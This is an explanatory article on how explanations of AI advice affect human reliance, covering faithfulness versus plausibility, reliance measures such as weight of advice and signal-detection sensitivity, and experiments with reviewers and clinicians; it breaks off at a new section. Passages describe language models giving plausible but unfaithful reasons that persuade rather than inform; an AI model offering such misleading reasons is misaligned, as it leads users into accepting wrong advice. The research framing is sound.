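# When AI explanations mislead: persuasion, distrust and the loss of critical judgement in human–AI decisions

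## What are explanations of AI advice, and what are they expected to do?

Many AI systems that advise people also give reasons for their advice. Researchers call these reasons explanations, whether they take the form of a coloured overlay on a medical scan, a list of weighted factors or a few sentences of prose. For example, a university reviewer might use such a system to screen applications. The system marks one application "reject" and gives its reasons in a fluent paragraph: the grades fell in the final year, the personal statement is vague, and the references praise little besides diligence. The reviewer can accept the recommendation or overrule it. What should the paragraph change, compared with prediction-only advice, which would give only the word "reject"?

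The explanation should help the reviewer judge whether the system's advice to reject an applicant is right. If the applicant is weak, it should make the weakness easier to see. If the applicant is strong and the system has misread a foreign grading scale as falling grades, the explanation should let the reviewer catch the mistake by checking the transcript. An explanation that makes rejection more convincing in both cases helps with the weak applicant but harms the strong one.

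### The advice setting

In the standard arrangement, an AI system makes a recommendation about one case, with or without an explanation. A person then considers the case, the recommendation and any explanation, and makes the final decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this AI-advised decision making. Psychologists had long studied the same arrangement between people as the "judge-advisor system", in which the judge takes advice but is responsible for the decision. In some versions the judge commits to an answer before seeing the advice (human-first), and in others only afterwards (AI-first).

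Either party may be wrong. For a single piece of advice that leaves four outcomes:

| | The reviewer follows the advice | The reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | A correct decision | Underreliance: the reviewer overrules a sound recommendation |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance: a strong applicant loses a place | The reviewer catches the error |

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice must still find the right answer. A doctor, for example, may reject one mistaken diagnosis and settle on another.

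As an illustration, suppose the system is right about 80 applications in every 100. A reviewer who always follows it gets 80 right, however good their own judgement. A reviewer who overrules 10 of the 20 errors and 4 of the 80 sound recommendations gains 10 correct decisions and loses 4, ending at 86. If that reviewer would have got fewer than 86 right alone, the pair has achieved complementary performance, meaning that the two do better together than either does alone. A reviewer who overrules every tenth recommendation regardless of its merits can expect to lose 8 correct decisions and gain 2, ending at 74. The last two reviewers differ in discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is distinct from a general inclination to follow or resist advice.

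People can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice only if the errors follow some pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average, and reading the reasons for a particular recommendation would be wasted effort.

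Grading reliance by outcome can give the same decision different grades. Fok imagines two loan applications with identical records. The system gives both the same favourable recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the table above, a lender who followed the advice both times relied well once and overrelied once, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok would instead judge reliance by whether the person followed the system when it could be expected to do better than the person. This objection is strong for predictions about people's futures, but weaker when the person could have found the correct answer, as with the misread transcript. Experimenters still mostly grade by outcome. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found three competing schemes for classifying reliance across 22 experiments, and all three compare the person's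 decision with the correct answer.

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, although people often use "trust" to mean accepting a recommendation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition that later work adopted. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows the advice. Trust increases reliance, but workload, time and confidence in one's own ability also affect it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Conversely, someone who generally trusts an adviser may decide that the adviser is wrong in a particular case.

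Trust can also be higher than a system's abilities warrant (overtrust) or lower (undertrust). Undertrust tends to produce underreliance. Even when people's overall trust matches the system's average accuracy, it doesn't help them judge which answers to rely on. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) describes a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than chance, so nobody should trust it in general. But if an explanation reveals that the model, say one that scores credit, is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others, a loan officer has grounds to trust it in particular cases, even though its accuracy has not changed. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, rather than having a high opinion of it.

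Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which cannot show whether people followed the right advice. A reviewer may report more trust after reading a well-written explanation and still make the same mistakes.

### Kinds of explanation

Six kinds come up again and again.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature scores | A model predicts flu; sneezing and headache count towards it, the absence of fatigue counts against it |
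| Heatmap | A coloured patch on a lung scan marks the area that weighed most in a cancer diagnosis |
| Similar cases | Three earlier applicants with nearly the same record, and how each of them fared |
| Narrative explanation | The paragraph of prose under the word "reject" |
| Displayed reasoning | The step-by-step text a language model produced before its answer: it converts the grades, compares them with the entry requirement, then concludes |
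| Cited source | The answer "Ulm" to the question of where Einstein was born, with the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace |

The flu example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a widely used method for producing feature scores. LIME doesn't look inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some items missing, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using only a handful of items and giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The weights in that sum become the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* in the neighbourhood defined by *π*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The doctor therefore sees a description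 of *g*, which behaves like the real model for cases close to this patient's.

The same content can be presented in different formats. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) showed feature scores as red and green highlighting in a table of data, as a bar chart and as running text. A written explanation may therefore report scores that some method computed from the model, or it may not be based on any such calculation.

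A language model's written explanations are usually of the latter kind. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that the model generates its reasons by the same process as its answers, with no separate access to how an answer came about. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. Displayed reasoning comes before the answer and can influence it, but it may leave out some of what affected the answer.

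### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing without being true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. Their example of plausibility without guaranteed faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations people have written. It learns to produce the sort of reasons people give, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to what the model did. The paragraph about the applicant might cite falling grades when the applicant's postcode had changed the recommendation. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes plausible but unfaithful reasons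 for the real ones.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their approval can only measure plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires interfering with the model. For instance, a heatmap is meant to show which parts of the input mattered, so if it is faithful, erasing those parts should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation will pass every such test, since it simplifies the model and must therefore differ from it somewhere. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for its purpose.

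The erasure test is doubtful for language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may use knowledge from its training to give the same answer after the relevant words are removed, and that removing even a comma can change an answer for no reason a person would recognise. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that demand for user-friendly interfaces drives developers to make language models' explanations more plausible, which may leave them less faithful.

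Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters to the person deciding. Fok holds that for a single decision, it matters less than whether the explanation lets the reader confirm the answer. If the reader can confirm it, the explanation need not show how the system reached it. A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg partly supports this view. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The heatmap would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning, yet users would make better decisions with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues take the stricter view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Fok's position seems right for readers who can check the answer itself, but those who cannot, and who treat the explanation as evidence of how the system works, need it to be faithful.

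### The case for explanations

Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so a printed trace of the steps could serve as an explanation. Systems that learn from data performed better, but people could not read their internal representations. In August 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, invited proposals to address this problem. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asked for systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Its example was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm that searches large amounts of data has recommended a certain activity for investigation. The four-year programme began in May 2017 with eleven development teams and a twelfth team working on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial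 Intelligence Program* (2019), present the goal as a user who can think, "I know when to trust you".

Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example of an explanation doing what its advocates hoped. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of messages not used in training. LIME's scores showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader could spot this problem at a glance from the scores, but not from the accuracy figure.

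Explanations are expected to help people decide whether to accept each piece of AI advice. Wrong advice often rests on bad reasons, and an explanation shows the reasons so that readers can check them against what they know about the field. If they then accept advice when the reasons look good and reject it when they look bad, both overreliance and underreliance should fall.

All of this depends on the reader making the comparison. Spillner and colleagues observe that expecting people to catch errors assumes they consider explanations in enough detail to do so. This takes a critical stance, which means being ready to check advice against their own evidence and reject it when the check fails. A reviewer with two hundred files to get through may take the paragraph as a sign that there are reasons for the advice, and never open the transcript.

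A willing reader may also find that there is little to check, or that checking takes as long as doing the task alone. The effort needed to find out whether advice is right is called its verification cost. Checking Einstein's birthplace takes a few seconds, provided the reader trusts the encyclopedia. Fok contrasts this with a film review that a model has wrongly classed as positive. The model highlights the critic's praise for the special effects and the theme, but the critic later concludes that the film was terrible. Only someone who reads the whole review will notice the mistake. A system also sometimes reaches the right answer for a wrong reason, and a careful reader who spots the wrong reason may reject good advice.

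One worry is that explanations persuade too well, and the opposite worry is that people ignore advice they should take. Neither failure is new. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also recall paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Ribeiro and colleagues started from the problem seen in the paper mills, that people who do not trust a model will not use it. They cited as a benefit of explanations that they had increased people's acceptance of film recommendations and other automated advice. Higher acceptance would have been useful in the paper mills, if the controllers were as good as their makers believed. It would not have helped the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who already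 trusted the navigation system too much and needed a reason to check it.

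## How can we measure whether an explanation informed people or only persuaded them?

An explanation informs people when it helps them tell right advice from wrong, and persuades them when it makes them more willing to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. The two effects can occur together, and either can raise accuracy, so experimenters have to examine responses to right and wrong advice separately, but not all of them do. When Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments on appropriate reliance, they excluded several that had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of answer.

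### Why agreement, accuracy and trust scores fall short

If a reviewer was already going to reject an application, the system's "reject" didn't change the decision, but a count of agreements still includes the case. Such cases can make up most of the agreements. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four medical studies with more than 300 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. The clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's advice in 79% of cases, but they switched to the AI's answer after only 7% of its recommendations.

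Accuracy is also an ambiguous measure. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people's decisions can become more accurate solely because they follow more of the AI's advice. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A person who follows half its recommendations, picked at random, gets 50% right on average. If a persuasive explanation raises that share to 80%, still at random, the person gets 62% right without getting any better at spotting the AI's errors.

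Questionnaires measure an attitude that predicts behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on a system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Self-rated reliance was higher among people who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. People's sense that they understand a system is also an unreliable measure. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested explanations that used feature scores, examples or both on 274 people. Explanations that included examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong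 advice.

### Measuring changes of mind

If people answer once before the advice and again after it, an experimenter can see what the advice changed. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to estimate how likely couples who had met at speed-dating events were to want a second date, and then to revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 55% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is above 1 if they overshoot the advice and below 0 if they move away from it. It is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. Some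 researchers use absolute differences, as in the version that Campagner and colleagues give. A move from 40% down to 25% then also scores 0.5, as if the person had moved towards the advice.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Ahn and colleagues found that showing people the true outcome after each prediction raised the weight they gave to later advice more reliably than explaining the model did, but improved their accuracy only modestly. To learn whether people distinguished good advice from bad, an experimenter would have to average the weights separately for advice that was better than their first estimate and advice that was worse.

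Schemmer and colleagues built that separation into two measures for answers that are simply right or wrong:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their right answer / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a perfectly discerning person would score 1 on each. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, because those cases do not show whose judgement the person relied on.

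Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the other also saw words highlighted according to their LIME scores. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, a difference well within chance. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

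People without explanations gave way to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time, so they were mostly sticking to their first answers whatever the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighting, people gave way to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, which is weak evidence that it made them slightly more discerning. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people cannot simply have followed more advice, since relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. But the range of changes compatible with their test statistic runs from a fall of about ten percentage points, which would be as large as the gain in relative AI reliance, to a rise of about five.

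Error recovery is the share of all wrong-advice cases in which the person rejects the advice and gives the right answer. It can be measured without recording the person's answer before they see the advice. It also includes cases in which the person was wrong at first, which relative self-reliance leaves out. For example, a reviewer may misread a foreign grading scale, just as the system did, and then notice the mistake on reading "falling grades" in the explanation. Advocates of explanations hope for this kind of correction.

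Some researchers combine cases of right and wrong advice in a single score, which can hide a failure to recover from the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people successfully overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did not have a detectably different effect on whether people followed right advice than on whether they followed wrong advice, so the higher overall score is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

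### Separating discernment from willingness to follow

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people telling right advice from wrong. The theory assumes that each recommendation strikes the person as more or less sound, and that the person follows it if the impression is strong enough. Right advice makes a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the person's behaviour:

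d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

*H* is the rate of following right advice and *F* the rate of following wrong advice. *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the peaks of the curves for right and wrong advice. The criterion, *c*, is how strong an impression the person requires before following advice. It is negative for someone inclined to follow advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it. An explanation that makes all advice sound better lowers *c* without changing d′. An explanation raises d′ only if it makes right advice look better relative to wrong advice.

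Suppose an experimenter gives people a two-choice task, with these results:

| | Prediction-only advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice (*H*) | 80% | 86% |
| Follow wrong advice (*F*) | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.42 | −0.67 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right in 40 of 100 cases | 62.0% | 58.4% |

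The explanation has made people more likely to follow the AI's advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Whether this helps them depends on how often the AI is right. With only two choices, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so people's accuracy is *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *H* is the share of right advice they accept and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept. When the AI is right in 70 cases of 100, people without the explanation get 56 of those 70 right and 15 of the other 30, for a total of 71. With the explanation they get 60.2 and 12, for a total of 72.2. When the AI is right in only 40 cases of 100, people get 3.6 fewer cases right with the explanation than without it.

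The explanation breaks even when the gain on right advice equals the loss on wrong advice. That gives 6*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so *p* is 62.5%. An experimenter whose AI was right more often than that would report that the explanation improved decisions, and one whose AI was right less often would report that it made them worse, even though people reacted to the explanation in the same way. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice were three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the AI would have to be right about 83% of the time for the explanation to break even.

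If we subtracted *F* from *H* instead, people would appear to have become less discerning, because the gap shrinks from 30 points to 26. The *z* function corrects for the fact that a percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale than in the middle, but it assumes equal bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) therefore uses a related measure, A′, which does not assume any particular curve. Here A′ is 0.74 in both conditions, on a scale where 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

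When someone follows all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, *z* is infinite. To avoid this, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases. A person who followed all eight pieces of right advice would then get a rate of 8.5/9, or 94%.

Berger and colleagues calculated *H* and *F* only for cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards keeping their own answers. Four of the datasets included conditions with explanations, and they found no clear overall change in either number.

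### Technology dominance and influence

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, started from a different concern, the power an AI system can exert over human judgement, which they call technology dominance. It can be harmful, when people give up right answers for wrong advice (automation bias), or useful, when right advice corrects their mistakes (algorithm appreciation). To measure both, they sort decisions into eight patterns. In the table, 1 stands for right and 0 for wrong.

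| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Detrimental reliance |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Beneficial reliance |

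The vocabulary is awkward, since "beneficial over-reliance" here means accepting a right correction. The measures themselves are odds ratios. With *N* for the total number of cases, automation bias is:

[detrimental over-reliance / (*N* − detrimental over-reliance)] × [(*N* − beneficial self-reliance) / beneficial self-reliance]

Suppose a doctor decides 100 cases, and in 20 of them the doctor's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. The doctor switches to the AI's answer in 8 of these and keeps the right answer in 12. Relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and the automation-bias ratio is (8/92) × (88/12), or about 0.64. The ratio is 1 when people switch as often as they keep their answer, which is a relative self-reliance of 50%. Campagner and colleagues write that it reaches 1 when relative self-reliance is zero, but their formula gives infinity there. A companion ratio compares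 how often people reject right advice after a wrong first answer with how often they accept it. Cabitza's group has called this detrimental algorithmic aversion and, more recently, self-anchoring bias.

Either ratio can mislead when read alone, for the same reason that relative self-reliance can. In one of Campagner and colleagues' studies, twelve radiologists who read knee scans had an automation-bias ratio of only 0.02. Their self-anchoring ratio was 6.94, so they avoided being misled mainly by resisting nearly all advice. Seven orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures scored 0.19 and 0.20 on the same two ratios. They usually resisted wrong advice and accepted right advice, as discerning readers would, although they judged only twelve images each.

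Campagner and colleagues went on to ask how much an AI changes people's minds, and whether the changes are for the better. Their main additions can be computed from the same patterns, with confidence ratings in one case:

- Dominance strength is the share of recommendations after which people changed their answer, and dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes.
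- The influence index is the agreement between people and the AI after the advice, minus their agreement before it, with both figures corrected for chance. A high value shows that the AI swayed people, whether rightly or wrongly.
- Appropriate influence is 1 − (1 − *A*)/(1 − *E*), where *A* is the observed share of appropriate responses and *E* the share that chance would produce.

The scoring of the last measure is flawed. When the person and the AI are both right from the start, Campagner and colleagues count the response as appropriate only if the person's confidence rises. A doctor who is already certain cannot become more confident, so a correct decision counts as a failure. This may be why the orthopaedists scored −0.22, apparently worse than chance, even though advice had doubled their odds of a correct decision. The influence index and the orientation score are easier to interpret.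 All these measures describe the effect of AI support as a whole, so to isolate an explanation's effect, researchers have to compare scores between groups with and without the explanation.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

So far, every measure grades people by whether the advice turned out to be right. They cannot show how much better anyone could have done with the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, supply that comparison. They imagine an ideal chooser who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how often each tends to be right in cases of that sort, and picks the better bet. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's, and then compare four scores:

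- the baseline, which is the better of always following the person and always following the AI
- the benchmark, which is the ideal chooser's score
- the constrained benchmark, which is the ideal chooser's score if it must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did
- the participants' actual score

Suppose these are 70, 90, 88 and 74 correct decisions out of 100. Participants could then improve on the baseline by at most 20 decisions. They lost 2 of those 20 by following the AI too often or too seldom (reliance loss, 10%) and 14 by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss, 70%). An explanation that changed only how often people followed the AI could recover at most the 2.

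Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with and without AI explanations. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all the loss in performance came from poor discrimination rather than over-reliance. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Because each question was unique, the main calculation gave the ideal chooser something close to hindsight, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. The conclusions held when the researchers grouped similar questions to limit this advantage.

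The baseline and benchmark can also show that a task is unsuitable. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the ideal chooser gained almost nothing from their answers. No explanation could have produced much complementary performance on that task.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, extended the approach to explanations. They proved that an ideal user gains nothing from an explanation computed from the case and the prediction, because that user has already drawn every useful inference from them. Such an explanation can therefore help only people who have missed some of those inferences. The proof does not cover a cited source or a rationale that brings in outside facts. They recommend estimating three quantities in order. The theoretic value is what an ideal user would gain from the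 case information over knowing only how common each outcome is. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's unaided decisions do not capture. The behavioural value is the actual effect of giving people the explanation. In an example with chest X-rays, the theoretic value was about a quarter of the baseline score, so there was room for an explanation to help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses similar reasoning to identify information that people's decisions leave unused.

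### What an experiment needs

To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice, researchers need to randomly assign some people to get the AI's prediction without an explanation. Comparing people who have no AI with people who get explained predictions confounds the two effects.

The study must also include enough wrong advice, in a known proportion. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose reviews for the study so that half the advice was wrong. This gives a better estimate of *F*, but makes the observed accuracy specific to the experiment. Researchers can use *H* and *F* to recalculate accuracy for a more realistic AI if people would behave the same way with it. They might not, because earlier work that Schoeffer and colleagues cite found that people soon rely too much on highly reliable automation and too little on unreliable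 automation.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to check advice. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed fee. They also withheld feedback during the main task, which matters because people who learn the outcomes change how much they rely on later advice, as Ahn and colleagues found.

To distinguish informing from persuading, a study needs to test whether an explanation affects responses to right and wrong advice differently, and samples are often too small for this. A significant change in responses to one kind of advice and a non-significant change in responses to the other do not establish that the effects differ. If responses varied as much as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, a study would need about 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in relative self-reliance alone.

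### What can be measured in each setting

Human-first studies support all the measures above, which helps explain why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence. But committing to an answer may change how people treat the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and note that many real decisions include no such step. A long gap between the two answers can weaken this anchoring. In a study by Reverberi and colleagues, which Berger's team reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips alone and then again with AI advice at least two weeks later. However, doctors sometimes change their minds without any advice, and this design can't separate those changes from the effect of the advice. A control group that judges the cases twice without advice would show how often such changes happen.

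In AI-first studies, researchers can compute accuracy, error recovery, d′ and *c*, but not the weight of advice or the two relative reliance measures for individual people. They also need to interpret d′ differently, because it can reflect a person's own skill at the task. Someone who never looks at the advice and gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, whether or not the AI does, will appear to follow 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.68. Only the difference in d′ between randomly assigned groups with and without explanations can show what the explanation added.

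Adding a group that gets no AI advice lets researchers estimate how many people switched to the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues compare the groups case by case. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI's answer and 25% of people with advice do, then about 15 of every 40 people who would have disagreed have switched, or 37.5%. When a group with advice agreed with the AI less often than the group without it, Berger and colleagues set the switching rate to zero, which can distort the averages if groups are small.

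A multi-stage reveal adds a step, so that people answer alone, again after seeing the prediction, and once more after seeing the explanation. Researchers can apply every human-first measure at each step and count, for instance, how many people rejected a correct prediction but accepted it after reading the explanation. Chanda and colleagues, whose data Berger's team also used, had 116 dermatologists assess the same images of skin lesions in all three phases. In Campagner and colleagues' study of heart traces, 21 medical professionals completed all three steps for each of 20 cases. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant, which let the researchers vary the quality of the explanations independently of the advice. The weakness of a fixed order is that people always get another chance to think when they see the explanation, so a comparison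 group should get the same extra look at the case without one.

Rapid screening, where people spend only seconds on each case, usually leaves no time for a first answer before they see the AI's. The AI-first measures therefore apply, along with time per case, since an explanation that takes ten seconds to read may take more time than it saves. The main obstacle is that errors are rare. A reader who sees 500 scans with wrong advice on 2% of them sees only ten errors. If the reader accepts five, the true rate of following wrong advice could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Researchers therefore need many readers, or many more cases with planted errors, though planting too many would alert the readers and spoil the test.

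In an open conversation with a language model, advice doesn't come at a single moment. The model may make a dozen claims over several exchanges, and what it writes depends on what the user asks. One solution is to test how people check a fixed text. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a task in which people correct an AI-assisted text that contains a known number of true and unsupported statements. *H* is now the share of unsupported statements they correct, and *F* the share of true statements they wrongly change. Sensitivity keeps its meaning, but the sign of *c* reverses, so a positive value indicates someone who leaves too many statements unchanged. To study a live conversation, researchers can randomly assign people to versions of the model that do or do not give reasons, ask for their estimates before and after the conversation, and compute the weight of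 advice.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral choices may have no single correct answer. Accuracy, d′ and error recovery are meaningless without one, but researchers can still measure influence. They could also randomise which option the model recommends. If its reasons move people equally far towards either option, the model is probably persuading them rather than helping them work out what they prefer.

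In field work, people often learn the right answer too late or never. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the example of a doctor who decides against a biopsy and so cannot observe whether the disease was present. Researchers can compute agreement and overrides from ordinary records, and also switching and the influence index if staff log a first opinion. None of these measures can separate information from persuasion. To do that, researchers need to give explanations to some staff or cases at random and obtain right answers from elsewhere, for instance through long follow-up, an expert panel or old cases with known outcomes mixed into the normal workload. Old cases are commonly drawn from biopsy results, which cover only patients whom a doctor already found suspicious. People's ability to catch errors on those cases may differ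 from their ability on patients who were never biopsied.

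## Why would an explanation make people less critical?

An explanation gives people more to check the advice against, so it is not obvious why it would ever make them check less. Most proposed answers describe a bias in which stated reasons reassure people more than they should. A rival account is that people decide, fairly sensibly, when checking is worth the effort. Any test of these ideas has to start with how people respond to an answer given without reasons.

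### What an answer does without reasons

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model instructed to reply briefly. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text, so the model nearly always got them wrong.

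| Experiment | Said "I don't know" without AI | Said "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
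| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was just as large. The second experiment also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it.

Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering paid only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Going by the figures for the fourth experiment, people without the AI lost an average of 0.7 cents per question, while people with it lost 6.5 cents because they answered 79% of the questions wrongly. Payment helped somewhat. In the third experiment it cut requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and with the AI available it raised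 accuracy in all three experiments that tested payment. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this. Payment raised that willingness by at most nine percentage points without the AI and six with it.

Participants who followed the AI's advice may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had little way of knowing that an AI that handles most questions well would fail on these six, and someone who believes an adviser is right 80% of the time should answer rather than abstain. The experiments don't show whether willingness to abstain falls as far when the AI is usually right.

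These results show that even without an explanation, as few as 1% to 8% of responses may be "I don't know". An explanation can hardly reduce that share further, so its effect has to be measured by comparing how often people accept wrong advice when they see an explanation and when they see only a prediction.

### Reasons as a cue

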